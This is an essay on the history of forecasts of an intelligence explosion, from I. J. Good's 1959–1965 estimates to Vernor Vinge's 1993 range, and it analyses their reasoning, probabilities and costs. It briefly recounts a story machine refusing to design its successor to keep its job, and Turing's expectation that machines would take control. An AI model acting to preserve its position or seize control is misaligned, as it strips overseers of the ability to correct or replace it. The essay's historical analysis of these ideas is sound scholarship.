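# Intelligence explosion timing forecasts from I. J. Good to Vernor Vinge

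## What the two forecasts claimed and the ideas behind them

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines design successively better machines and soon leave human intelligence far behind. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good thought it "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which he defined as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. He based this forecast mainly on expected advances in electronics and a theory of the brain. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote of the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He argued mainly from the steady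 improvement of computer hardware.

Good and Vinge forecast slightly different events. Good's forecast requires a machine that beats every human at every intellectual activity. Vinge's covers any entity of greater-than-human intelligence, including a biologically improved person, a computer network that "wakes up", or a person working so closely with a computer that the pair counts as superhuman. He used "intelligence amplification" to mean raising human ability through computers, networks or interfaces, without building a separate artificial mind. Reaching superhuman intelligence this way would fulfil Vinge's forecast but not Good's.

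### The two forecasters

Good (1916–2009) took a doctorate in mathematics at Cambridge and in May 1941 joined Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, where he worked at first under Alan Turing, a founder of the theory of computing. The two discussed machine intelligence and automatic chess, according to MacTutor's online biography, *Irving John Good*. Good later became a main user of Colossus, an early electronic computer for codebreaking, and spent eleven years in British signals intelligence before he returned to academia. From 1967 he taught statistics in Virginia. Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009) counts him among the founders of modern Bayesian inference, which treats a probability as a degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in. His phrase "more probable than not" is therefore best read literally, as claiming only a degree of belief above one half.

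Vinge (1944–2024) also trained as a mathematician. He taught at San Diego State University from 1972 to 2000 and moved into computer science after he started "playing with real computers", according to Artdaily's *Vernor Vinge innovative science fiction novelist dies at 79*, a reprint of his New York Times obituary. He published science fiction from 1965, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor* praises the early picture of cyberspace in his novella *True Names* (1981). In his 1993 paper, a talk for a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre, he used "the Singularity" to mean the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and existing models of the future fail.

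### The explosion argument

Good needed only three sentences for the argument, and the philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), quotes them as its basic statement. Taken apart, they come to four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, far surpasses every human at every kind of intellectual work.
2. Designing machines is a kind of intellectual work.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
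4. Those machines could do the same in turn, and the process runs away from human intelligence.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

Step 3 doesn't strictly follow from the first two steps, which show only that the machine designs better than human engineers do. It also needs the assumption that a better designer produces a better product, so that if people could build something cleverer than themselves, that machine could presumably build something cleverer than itself. This is plausible, but it isn't part of the definition. A machine that could design a better successor also might not do so. Good mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it doesn't want to lose its job. He answered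 that such a machine could still improve itself gradually, by acquiring new equipment, until nobody would recognise it.

Step 4 depends on an unstated assumption about rates. Suppose the first redesign takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which never exceeds four years, however many redesigns there are. If every redesign gives a worthwhile improvement, the result is a runaway. Suppose instead that every redesign takes two years and brings half the gain of the previous one, say 10 points, then 5, then 2½. The total gain never exceeds 20 points, so there is no explosion. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he did not commit himself to either pattern. Vinge expected each new generation to arrive "on a still-shorter time scale", as the runaway case requires.

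Good's argument doesn't include a date. His first sentence begins with "Let", like a mathematical definition, and everything after it assumes that somebody has built the machine. All four steps would be the same if the first machine were built in 2190 instead of 1990. Chalmers did include timing when he turned the argument into formal premises, but only loosely. He wrote that human-level AI would come "before long", by which he meant within centuries, so a reader could accept all his premises and still think Good's and Vinge's forecasts were far too early.

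### Earlier versions without an arrival date

Other people had reached parts of this argument before 1965. The mathematician John von Neumann lectured in 1949 on automata that build other automata. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments by lukeprog (2012), reproduces a passage in which von Neumann held that such machines can build only machines simpler than themselves if they are below a critical level of complexity. Above that level the process "can become explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex and more capable. Two years later Turing gave a talk titled *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951) on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio discussion programme from Manchester. He thought that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control.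 He was describing how soon machines would overtake people after machine thinking started, and he gave no year for when it would start.

The word "singularity" has a separate and vaguer origin. In his 1958 memoir *John von Neumann*, Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend, who had died the year before, about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in human life. Ulam wrote that humanity seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function approaches no limit, finite or infinite. Ulam dated neither the conversation nor the event, and his sentence doesn't make clear who supplied the phrase. It doesn't mention machine intelligence either. Vinge quoted the passage as a forerunner, but remarked that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress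 in mind, whereas superhuman intellect was central to his own idea.

### Possibility, arrival and speed

People who argue about these forecasts often merge three questions: whether anyone can build such a machine, when the first one will appear, and how fast things will move afterwards. Turing kept the first two apart in another talk, *Can digital computers think?*, which the BBC's Third Programme broadcast on 15 May 1951.

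Turing based his argument that machines could think on what he called universality. A digital computer, given a suitable programme and enough storage and speed, can imitate any other calculating machine. If a brain is a machine of that sort, so that one could in principle calculate what it will do, then a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain. Turing admitted that people could reasonably challenge these assumptions. The physicist Arthur Eddington, for one, had argued that quantum indeterminacy makes such a calculation impossible even in theory. Sound or not, Turing's argument, like Good's, does not depend on when it is made, and it would have been equally strong in 1851.

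Predicting an arrival date requires more premises, and Turing named the two most important. On hardware, he thought that imitating a brain would probably take a machine at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester computer, or else much better storage. On software, he said that nobody knew what programme to write. He compared the situation to trying to write a treatise on family life on Mars while stuck on a desert island, without enough paper or any idea what to put on it.

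The comparison shows why forecasters rely so heavily on hardware. They can measure a shortage of paper and work out when it will end. If storage doubles every two years, a hundredfold shortfall closes in a little over thirteen years; if it doubles every four years, it closes in about twenty-seven. But they have no growth curve from which to predict when people will learn about family life on Mars. They must either assume that the software will be ready when the hardware is or add a guessed delay, which can easily affect the predicted date more than the hardware calculation does.

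A technically possible machine also needs funding and enough people working on it before it can be built. Turing observed in 1951 that very little research had been done on how to programme a machine to think. Good expected his machine to be so expensive that its builders might struggle to raise the funds "without first building the machine!"

Turing thought it probable that by the end of the century a machine could answer typed questions so well that a questioner would find it extremely difficult to tell it from a man. He allowed far more time for machines that think more intelligently than people. He called that danger "remote but not astronomically remote" and said that, if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. Fourteen years later, Good forecast a machine that far surpasses every person by the end of the century, the same deadline Turing had given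 for a good imitation of a person.

How fast an intelligence explosion would unfold is a separate question from when it would begin. Vinge thought the runaway would probably be faster than any earlier technical revolution, and asked what the world might look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" after it began. He could be right about the date but wrong about the speed if the first entity of greater-than-human intelligence appeared in 2029 and the following decades brought only steady, manageable improvement. He could also be wrong about the date but right about the speed if it appeared in 2080 and an explosion followed within weeks.

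In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguished the intelligence explosion from "accelerating change", the thesis that technological change feeds on itself. The strong form of that thesis holds that technology follows smooth, typically exponential curves, which would make prediction possible. The dates in this field come largely from such curves. A forecaster who extends a hardware trend to 2030 and then predicts an intelligence explosion is making two separate arguments, so if one fails, the other may still hold.

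### What would show a dated forecast to be wrong

The novelist Samuel Butler wrote in 1863, in a passage that lukeprog also quotes, that "the time will come" when machines hold the real supremacy over the world. Because this prediction has no deadline, the passing of time can't count against it.

Dated claims about the arrival date, *T*, take several forms, and *T* can be "never." The boldest form is a single year, such as *T* = 1990. It is wrong if the machine arrives in 1989 or 1991, so hardly anyone can mean it literally. Usually the year is the middle of an unstated spread, and without the spread nobody can tell whether a ten-year miss is a small error or a large one.

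Vinge gave a range of dates, which is more informative than a deadline alone because it could prove wrong at either end, if the arrival came before 2005 or had not come by the end of 2030. But he said he would be "surprised" by either outcome, without giving a probability. A person might be surprised by something with a one in five chance, or only by something with a one in fifty chance. An arrival in 2035 would therefore count against his forecast, but his wording doesn't settle how much.

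Good's claim has the form of a probability by a deadline: the probability that *T* falls within the twentieth century is greater than ½. This commits him on possibility and timing together, because the figure is the product of two others:

P(arrival by the deadline) = P(arrival ever) × P(arrival by the deadline, if ever)

To agree with Good, someone 60 per cent confident that such a machine will ever exist must also believe that, if one is built, there is a more than 83 per cent chance it will be built in the twentieth century. Few people who doubt that it is possible would be that confident about the date. Good's claim also leaves open how the remaining probability, which might be nearly a half, is divided between later dates and never.

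No single outcome can refute a claim of this kind, since less probable things happen all the time, but the claim can still be scored. Good's paper "Rational Decisions" (1952), as MacTutor notes, proposed a way of encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates. The method scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever then happened. With logarithms to base 2, a forecaster who gave an event a 50 per cent chance loses 1 point if it doesn't happen. The loss is 3.3 points at 90 per cent and 6.6 at 99 per cent. By Good's own measure, a bare "more probable than not" carries only a small penalty if wrong. It is correspondingly weak as a prediction, since a forecaster who knows nothing and gives every question even odds also loses 1 point each time.

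Turing's thousand-year remark takes another form, a conditional date. He claimed that if machines ever surpass people, they will almost certainly do so by about 2951. Only a later arrival would count against him, and if machines never surpass people, the claim goes untested. A conditional forecast is useful when people can check whether its condition has been met. "Within twenty years of hardware parity", where hardware parity means that a computer's raw processing power equals the estimate for a human brain, can be tested only after people agree on that estimate. If estimates differ by a factor of a thousand and computers double in power every two years, the start of the twenty-year period can shift by twenty years.

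## Good's first dates: 1959 and 1962

Good's earliest published remarks on superhuman machines, in a review of *Calculating Instruments and Machines* by the English physicist Douglas Hartree, did not predict when such machines would arrive. Hartree had kept an open mind on whether anyone would build machines that "think for themselves". Good (1951), in *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books*, answered that if future machines could do this, then presumably so could machines designed before 1948, though perhaps inconveniently, if somebody wrote a suitable programme and put some random numbers in the machine's store. He added that a machine so nearly human, "or perhaps superhuman", could become "a modern oracle", and that it would probably overtake people intellectually once it could do its own programming.

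In 1962 Good cited this page as an early statement of the intelligence explosion, which slightly overstates what it contains. The review includes the idea that a machine able to write its own programmes crosses a threshold, but it doesn't mention machines designing better machines. It also treats the problem as entirely one of programming. By the time Good put a date on the explosion, he was also taking the number of neurons into account.

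### The 1958 lecture and its range of dates

On 17 December 1958 Good, then with Britain's Royal Naval Scientific Service, lectured at an IBM research laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York. IBM printed the talk in June 1959 as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good 1959). It mainly discussed the perceptron, a network of simplified artificial neurons. Its inventor, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, hoped it would learn to tell shapes apart through reinforcement, without precise programming. Good was optimistic about artificial brains, but not because of the perceptron's results, since he saw little evidence so far that it worked. Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems, nobody had properly reported the experiments, and Good had heard only "a rumour" that the machine could distinguish squares from circles. The first contribution Good credited to Rosenblatt was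 picking a good name and winning a lot of publicity, including a grant of $100,000.

The forecast comes near the end, where Good considered how much to spend on developing artificial brains and so had to guess the chances of success. He guessed that developing a "really useful" one would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", provided that people managed it within the next 100 years, which he thought "odds on". That gives a range of 13.3 to 30 years. Counted from the start of 1959, the range runs from 1972 to 1989, with a central estimate of 1979.

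Multiplying and dividing suits a waiting time because a waiting time can't be negative. If Good had been unsure of his 20 years by a factor of three, his range would have run from just under 7 years to 60. An additive range with the same upper end, 20 years plus or minus 40, would have started two decades before the lecture. Multiplying and dividing also suits research estimates because mistakes about speed multiply the time needed, so work at half the expected speed takes twice as long. The resulting range is lopsided, and Good's extended ten years after his estimate but less than seven years before it.

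He didn't say how likely the true date was to fall inside the range. The condition matters more, because it sets aside every case in which the machine comes after 2058 or never comes. "Odds on" means only more likely than not, so those cases could have had almost half of the total probability. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Good put the chance of success within a century at 60 per cent. Suppose also that he meant his range to cover two-thirds of those successes, with a sixth falling on each side and half coming before 1979. His beliefs would then have looked like this:

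| When a really useful artificial brain appears | Probability |
|---|---|
| Before 1972 | 10% |
| 1972 to 1978 | 20% |
| 1979 to 1988 | 20% |
| 1989 to 2058 | 10% |
| Later or never | 40% |

On these figures he would have given only a 30 per cent chance of success before 1979, the year that readers would naturally take as his prediction, and an even chance before 1989. He would have given only a 10 per cent chance of success in the seventy years after that. Other plausible figures produce a similar gap, since it comes from combining a narrow range with a weak "odds on". Good may have thought that the work would either succeed fairly soon or meet some unforeseen obstacle, but he didn't explain the gap. Someone who held the beliefs in the table and saw no such machine by 1989 should have cut the chance of one by 2058 from 60 per cent to 20 per cent.

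### Neurons, evolution and wiring

Good gave several reasons for and against an early date, but the number 20 does not follow from any of them. His reason against was the number of neurons in the human cerebral cortex, which he put at about five billion, and he added that the chimpanzee has almost as many. His reasons for were that he expected electronic units might, in ten years, be more reliable than neurons and perhaps a million times as fast, and that very small ones would be inexpensive.

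Good did not combine these figures, but together they imply that 5,000 units could, at best, keep pace with the whole cortex. A neuron takes about a millisecond to operate, so a unit a million times as fast would take a nanosecond and could at best stand in for a million neurons by dealing with them in turn. The machine would still have to store the state of every connection, and engineers would still have to work out which connections to make.

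Good argued that engineers should need far less time than evolution, which he called "extremely wasteful and blind", because people can direct artificial selection intelligently. But he conceded that evolution had worked for a very long time and over a wide area, and that someone could argue from this that making life out of chemicals might be easier than making an artificial brain. He replied that programmes on ordinary computers had already simulated intelligence with "some limited success". People can also study their own conscious thinking by introspection, which is no use in biochemistry, though he admitted that it doesn't work very well on unconscious thought.

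The lecture offered a way round part of the design problem. Identical twins have the same genes but different fingerprints, and Good attributed the difference to chance. The cortex is far more complicated than a fingerprint, so he thought it reasonable to suppose that its local wiring at birth is very largely random. Engineers might then be able to copy the brain's general structure without understanding it, by connecting a large network partly at random and letting it learn. He argued that a big enough random network would contain every network anyone would ever require. That helps only if training can pick out the useful ones. The perceptron was an attempt to do this, but it had not yet shown much. Good guessed that efficient machines would eventually combine a general-purpose computer, for the parts of thinking people had fully analysed, with partly random networks for the rest.

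Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was much less hopeful than Good about brain-like networks. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed early AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, quotes a 1963 article in which Shannon said that engineers given ten billion circuit elements would still "by no means, know how to connect them up" to simulate a brain. Shannon did not expect spectacular results within a decade or two unless neurophysiology made a breakthrough. He was nearly as confident as Good about hardware, though, and in 1961 had called it almost certain that much smaller components would arrive within ten years. The two disagreed mainly over whether learning could replace a wiring diagram. Good's date depends heavily on the answer, for which he had little evidence in 1958.

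### Critical size and the short transition

Good argued that a mechanical brain would probably not be "really useful" until it was near a "critical size". This connected the seemingly more modest goal of a useful brain to an intelligence explosion. In his view, a machine well below the critical size would do little to repay its cost, while one that reached it could take on serious intellectual work, including the design of machines. Von Neumann had used "critical size" for a threshold of complexity, rather than usefulness, in the 1949 lectures that lukeprog quotes.

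Good argued that once people had designed a good enough machine, "say at a cost of $100,000,000", they could use it to design a better one, and an explosion would "clearly occur". People would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines and would no longer need to work. Whether this led to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so it was important to give them the aim of serving human beings. Good expected people to go from having no first-rate machine to having large numbers of them after "only a very short transition period". If he was right, the first useful artificial brain and the explosion would arrive at nearly the same time, so his estimate of 20 years would apply to both. Muehlhauser also reads the passage as apparently predicting an intelligence explosion within a few decades.

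Good didn't say how short the transition would be. Later writers call this kind of change a takeoff and classify it by speed, and his wording would fit either a moderate or a fast one. In the *Superintelligence FAQ*'s example of a moderate takeoff, machines are still less intelligent than a smart adult late in one year and far more intelligent than Einstein the next, while a fast takeoff might take only days to go from below human level to far above it.

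The critical-size argument makes the forecast hard to check along the way. If machines show little ability until they are nearly large enough, we should expect disappointing results in 1965 or 1975 whether the explosion is three years away or three hundred. Good's notes to his 1962 essay include a similar warning from a correspondent, R. A. Fairthorne, who thought that experiments on artificial neural nets could be very misleading when the nets had too few components, much as small models can mislead mechanical engineers. This is a fair point, but it also means that failed small experiments can do little to correct an overoptimistic date.

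The $100 million machine would also be hard to fund. It would cost a thousand times as much as Rosenblatt's grant, and if no smaller machine was of much use, a funder would have to pay for it without having seen a cheaper version do anything valuable.

Good gave no evidence for the threshold beyond saying that it seemed probable. He considered the work on simulating intelligence with general-purpose computers "especially important" because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. Such programmes could be useful while still far below human ability. The transition is therefore very short only if brain-like machines reach the critical size before ordinary programming has closed much of the gap to human ability.

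### From a lizard to Newton

Good returned to the subject in 1962 in *The Scientist Speculates*, an anthology in which well-known researchers outlined ideas on the border of scientific thought. Its subtitle describes them as "partly-baked ideas". According to *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (Banks, 1996), Good conceived the book and was its general editor. His own chapter gives a fuller account of how people might reach an intelligence explosion.

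In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good wrote that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only a million of them in human form. He concluded that the main problem was "perhaps" to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. By "latent" he seems to have meant a capacity to learn, since he described the lizard as totally unable to play draughts and handicapped by its small brain. Once people had built this machine, he thought, they could probably build one at the level of a baby for many times the expense. A "further small percentage increase in cost" would bring them to the baby Newton and beyond. They could then educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

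The weak step is Good's claim that matching a lizard's intelligence is most of the problem. He inferred it from how long evolution took, but his figure of a million years covers only the human part. The ancestors of lizards and people separated a little over 300 million years ago. That is still less than a tenth of the history of life, so by Good's measure most of the development did come before the lizard. But much of that time went into developing cells, metabolism and bodies, which a machine builder can mostly ignore. Nervous systems are perhaps 600 million years old, so if the count starts with the first nerve cells, the lizard seems to be only about halfway to the human brain.

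Any such count also assumes that what took evolution longest will be hardest for engineers. Good had given a reason to doubt this in the IBM lecture, when he called evolution wasteful and blind. Evolution might have taken a very long time to produce something an engineer would find easy, or quickly produced something an engineer can't work out. Computers had already reversed the expected order in one respect. Nobody could yet build the lizard, but Good's essay mentions programmes that played draughts and one that proved the base angles of an isosceles triangle equal by comparing the triangle with its mirror image.

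The next step, from lizard to baby, treats the difference as mainly one of size, which money can buy. In a note, Good considered the danger that a brain with more than a certain number of neurons might have "insuperable problems of organisation" and become mentally unbalanced, just as businesses and countries can grow too large. That could explain why genius is linked to madness and why people in general aren't much cleverer. He preferred other explanations: geniuses and madmen were often mistreated in youth, human neurons may already be as small as they can be without too much noise in their signals, and a bigger head might make people top-heavy. If he was right about heads, a machine could be much larger than a human brain, since it wouldn't have that limit. But bodily limits don't show that larger brains would work properly, and nobody had built one to test this.

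The step from an ordinary baby to Newton has more support. People differ enormously in what they achieve, though their brains are broadly alike in size and structure, so a small physical difference can accompany a large intellectual one. The chimpanzee's neuron count, which Good had used in 1958 as a reason for caution, supports the same conclusion. But an engineer who could build an ordinary baby's brain and afford a slightly more expensive one would still need to know what to change, and that might take much more knowledge. By 1965 Good allowed a larger margin, and thought it "fairly probable" that doubling the cost of a machine with ordinary human attainments could make it ultraintelligent.

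Training the machine would also take time. Good expected people to teach it much like a child, by demonstration and reinforcement and later by talking to it. If it learned at a child's pace and had to be designing its successor in 1978, at the age of sixteen, its builders would have needed to switch it on in 1962, the year the essay appeared. He must have assumed that it would learn much faster. Fast components might make this possible, but the speed at which its human teachers could speak would still limit how quickly it learned from them.

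### The guess of 1978 and its cost

Good guessed, "for what it is worth", that "all this" would happen in 1978, this time without giving a range. That is almost exactly 20 years after the IBM lecture, so he had kept the centre of his earlier estimate, which was now sixteen years away. The lizard argument can't be the source of the year, because it orders the stages and gives some idea of their relative effort but doesn't estimate how long the first would take.

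It isn't entirely clear what had to happen by 1978. Good had just described an "explosive development in science", with medicine making giant strides every month and human scientists perhaps taking a back seat. A note defines "explosive" as far faster than has ever occurred before in any science. Science could meet that definition without an endless runaway, for example by speeding up tenfold and then levelling off. But "all this" also follows a passage in which American and Russian machines meet by satellite and decide to connect themselves into one, opening a possible route to world government, so a strict reading could require that by 1978 too.

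He gave the cost as a power of ten, which Muehlhauser transcribes as 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, or about $500 million with a range of $50 million to $5 billion. Like the 1959 range of dates, this range is multiplicative, but it extends by a factor of ten each way instead of one and a half. The earlier estimate of $100 million falls towards its lower end.

Good said he had put the cost so high because the human cortex has some 10 billion neurons, each with perhaps a hundred dendrites, the branches that receive signals. In 1958 he had given half as many neurons for the cortex and 10 billion for the whole brain. His central figure therefore allows five cents for each neuron, or a twentieth of a cent for each dendrite. He thought this might be an overestimate, because future components would work some million times as fast as a neuron. The figure covers only the price of parts in a working machine,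 not the cost of research if the wiring or the training proved difficult.

Good expected work on artificial intelligence to grow exponentially for about the next eight years. He named one development that people could watch for, the ability to programme a computer in ordinary typed language, and considered it very important in judging where the uses of artificial intelligence would reach saturation. He thought this would become possible if and only if nearly perfect machine translation did, since both would need a deep analysis of meaning. If programming alone could not achieve it, he thought people might have to build machines with partly random, brain-like networks.

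Some leading AI researchers were about as optimistic. Muehlhauser quotes Herbert Simon's 1960 forecast that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do", though Simon also expected people to keep an advantage in many jobs. Marvin Minsky, then 33, said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". Good's date was more definite than either forecast, but in 1965 he replaced it with a looser deadline, the end of the century. Muehlhauser thinks someone who had studied the field for more than forty hours at the time would probably have ended up closer to Shannon, who thought in 1963 that machines cleverer than people were a long way off, if they came at all.

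### A possible ceiling

Good acknowledged that he might be wrong and that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. People would then have to settle for machines with only "a modicum of intelligence" and an immense store of information. He expected even these to be "fantastically useful" for finding information and almost certain to transform scientific research and trading methods. They would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, although most of it would seem uninspired by gifted human standards. This is hard to reconcile with his 1958 lecture, in which he thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to the critical size. If machines well short of human ability can transform science and trade, people would probably get considerable warning before an explosion.

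If there were a ceiling, the main hope for explosive progress would be to breed men and women of greater genius than any before them. These people might even find a way past the ceiling once they worked on the problem. Good thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling, the same phrase he had used for success within a century. "Odds on" can mean little more than an even chance, so 1978 is best read as his guess if there was no fundamental obstacle.

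An editor's note at the end of the essay raises a different doubt, that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make headway. The note's example is psychical research, where many of the best scientists had worked for decades without decisive progress. The example is odd because the lack of progress may only mean that there was nothing to find. The general objection is sounder, because an intelligent machine may still have to wait for experiments, so science could speed up much less than the machine's intelligence would suggest.

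## Good's 1965 estimate: more likely than not within the twentieth century

Good published his best-known forecast in 1965, but he had drafted the paper containing it by April 1963, only a year after his earlier guess of 1978 appeared. He based the paper on talks he gave at a conference on biocommunications in Los Angeles in October 1962 and at an electrical engineers' meeting in January 1963, and he amended the draft slightly in May 1964. His earlier guess was for a date sixteen years ahead, whereas the new deadline, the end of the century, was more than thirty-six years away.

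Good's estimate appears in the paper's Conclusions, which he introduced as "primarily the opinions of the writer". He thought any conclusions about ultraintelligent machines had to be opinions at that time. He gave no calculation for the date. The only other future year he mentioned is 1980, by which he expected much faster computers and impressive joint work by people and machines. He was advocating the machine as well as predicting it, since he opened the paper by saying that human survival depends on building one early. His reasons for expecting it by 2000 rather than by 2050 are scattered through the paper and mostly implicit.

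The sentence also joins two claims, that people would build the machine within the century and that it would lead to an intelligence explosion. Good was sure of the second, so including it barely lowered his overall probability. Someone who thinks an explosion is only 80 per cent likely if the machine is built must give the machine more than a 62.5 per cent chance of arriving by 2000 to agree with the whole sentence.

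### From neuron counts to a parallel machine

Good began his technical argument by comparing the speed of computers with the number of connections in the brain. He expected that by 1980 large computers would "surely" run at a billion pulses per second, about a million times the rate of a neuron. But each of the cortex's five billion neurons has thousands of synapses, the junctions where one neuron acts on another, and they all work at once. He concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would "fairly probably" need to be ultraparallel, with a vast number of units working at once.

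Good left the arithmetic to his readers. If each neuron has a thousand synapses, the cortex has five trillion, and the machine would need at least five million of the faster units to match them. This agrees with Good's guess that only a machine with millions of parallel units could compete with the brain at recall. But he had also heard an estimate of 300,000 synapses per neuron at one of the meetings, which would raise the requirement to 1.5 billion units. If the number of units that a given sum buys doubles every two years, going from the lower requirement to the higher one would take more than sixteen years.

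Good admitted that the parallel design might be unnecessary. Neurons are unreliable, and the brain must compensate partly by doing the same work several times. A machine with reliable parts might therefore need far fewer operations per second. He thought it "just possible" that a conventional design would work, but disliked the waste of leaving most of a machine idle at any moment.

Parallel working appealed to Good mainly as a way to search memory. He reckoned that nobody can learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, which is one every two and a half minutes of waking life for seventy years. Computers could already store that many, but they could not quickly find the right one from a few vague clues, as people do when they remember a name. Good thought that imitating this ability would be a big step towards ultraintelligence. He was almost certain that the brain searches its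 memories in parallel, because neurons conduct too slowly for it to search them one after another.

He therefore assumed that the machine would contain a very large artificial neural network, with an ordinary computer and a multimillion-dollar information store at its command. Wiring so many units together would be hard, so he suggested giving each one a tiny radio transmitter and receiver. Units tuned to nearly the same frequency would be connected, and a closer match would make the connection stronger. He still expected people to teach the network by reinforcement, like a child, and now suggested giving it artificial limbs and senses of sight and touch so that its teachers could see what it was doing. It would have to learn ordinary language easily, so that they could instruct it quickly and it could later instruct them.

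Good gave a date only for the speed of computers. He didn't estimate when radio-linked neurons would become available, or when anyone would know how to arrange them properly. The speed forecast makes an ultraintelligent machine before 2000 easier to imagine, but a computer can run at a billion pulses per second without being intelligent.

### How a network might learn meanings

Good still hoped that a large network would organise itself as it learned, so that engineers would not need the wiring diagram that Shannon thought they lacked. He devoted the longest part of his paper to a theory of how this might happen in the brain.

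The theory modifies one by the psychologist Donald Hebb. Hebb supposed that a familiar word or idea corresponds to a cell assembly, a large group of neurons that excite one another and stay active together for up to about half a second. An active assembly suppresses most other activity in the cortex, so people have one conscious thought at a time. Good added subassemblies, smaller and more tightly connected groups within an assembly. When an assembly tires and breaks up, some of its subassemblies stay active, typically for about ten seconds. These traces of recent thoughts help determine which assembly becomes active next.

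Good illustrated this with the mathematician A. C. Aitken, who could recite several hundred digits of pi. One digit isn't enough to determine the next, since 5 is followed by 9, 3 and 8 at different places near the start. But if no run of six digits occurs twice in the part he memorised, the last six always determine the next one, so 415926 leads to 5. Each recited digit would leave subassemblies active that fade at different rates. Those still active would reflect which digits came before and how recently, and together they could activate the right assembly.

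Good similarly treated a statement's meaning to a listener as its tendency to bring on certain later thoughts. He took the physical form of this meaning to be the set of subassemblies that the statement leaves active, which allows the brain to store what somebody said without storing the words. For illustration, he supposed that people can express each proposition in a hundred ways. A brain that stored wordings would then need 10,000 links (100 × 100) to connect two propositions, while a brain that stored meanings would need a single link.

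Overlapping assemblies might also reduce the storage needed for associations. A vocabulary of 30,000 words contains 450 million pairs, and Good thought it hardly practical for a conventional machine to keep the strength of every association immediately available. There are also 4.5 trillion sets of three words, and a set can suggest something that none of its pairs does. In Good's theory, the brain doesn't need a separate entry for each set, because the neurons that several assemblies share can represent their joint influence.

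He guessed that a word's assembly takes up about a thirtieth of the cortex. If assemblies overlap by chance, the number of neurons common to *q* of them is

5,000,000,000 ÷ 30^*q*

This is about 5.6 million neurons for two words and about seven neurons for six words, but less than one neuron for seven words. The brain could therefore consider up to about six clues together. Good thought this would usually be enough, since statisticians find that they can generally ignore more complicated interactions.

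If the theory was right, engineers could build the machine without first solving the problem of meaning. They would choose the network's general structure and a few numerical settings, and training would determine the rest. Good thought builders could make up for poor design with money and complexity. He wrote that a well-designed machine with a billion components might be "educable to ultraintelligence", but that a much more careless design with ten trillion might be equally good.

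This is probably the paper's best argument for a date a few decades away. It assumes that 10,000 times as much hardware could make up for not knowing how to design the machine well, and hardware was improving quickly. With a doubling every two years, engineers would gain a factor of 10,000 in about twenty-seven years, even if they learned nothing about design. The argument fails if the careless design lacks something essential, because then no number of components will help.

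Good's account of the difficulties shows how easily this could happen. Hebb's original theory had no inhibition, the process by which one neuron stops another from firing. Hebb's student P. M. Milner pointed out that an assembly would then spread until it filled the whole cortex, leaving room for only one thought. But too much inhibition would make the activity die out. Good's deliberately simple model assumes that one active inhibitory connection is enough to silence a neuron. If a fraction *b* of the neurons is active and each neuron has *m* inhibitory connections, the chance that none of those connections is active is (1 − *b*)^*m*. This chance has to be greater than *b*, or the activity can't sustain itself. For a fifteenth of the cortex to be active at once, each neuron can have only a few dozen inhibitory connections, out of thousands of synapses. Good doubted that biochemistry could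 set the number so accurately without some feedback, and he proposed that a central region of the brain regulates the cortex's overall activity.

Good did not know the right settings for a machine, and nobody had proved that a cortex could hold enough distinct assemblies. He suggested that if mathematicians couldn't settle the question, engineers might try smaller networks first and then build one with the thin, flat proportions of the cortex, 50 neurons deep and 10,000 by 10,000 across. With five billion neurons, it would be as large as the cortex itself. He warned that without better theory the amount of experimentation "might be prohibitive".

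### The megakeynes and the millikeynes

Good thought $100 billion might pay for a simulation of all the neurons in a brain, at $10 per artificial neuron. That covers ten billion neurons, the number he had given for the whole brain in his 1958 lecture. To judge whether such a machine was worth its price, he used the economist John Maynard Keynes as a unit of value. C. F. Carter had estimated that Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world. An ultraintelligent machine would by definition be worth far more. Good thought a million times as much, or one "megakeynes", might not be an extravagant estimate, because the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely. But he doubted that funders would provide more than a thousandth of a keynes.

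| Amount | In pounds | What it stood for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megakeynes | 10^17 | Possible value of an ultraintelligent machine |
| 1 keynes | 10^11 | Carter's minimum estimate of Keynes's value to the world |
| 1 millikeynes | 10^8 | The most that Good expected funders to provide |

A gamble breaks even on average when the chance of success multiplied by the prize equals the stake. If funders spend a millikeynes on the chance of a megakeynes, the break-even chance is

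10^8 ÷ 10^17 = 10^−9

or one in a billion. On these figures almost any serious attempt would be worth funding.

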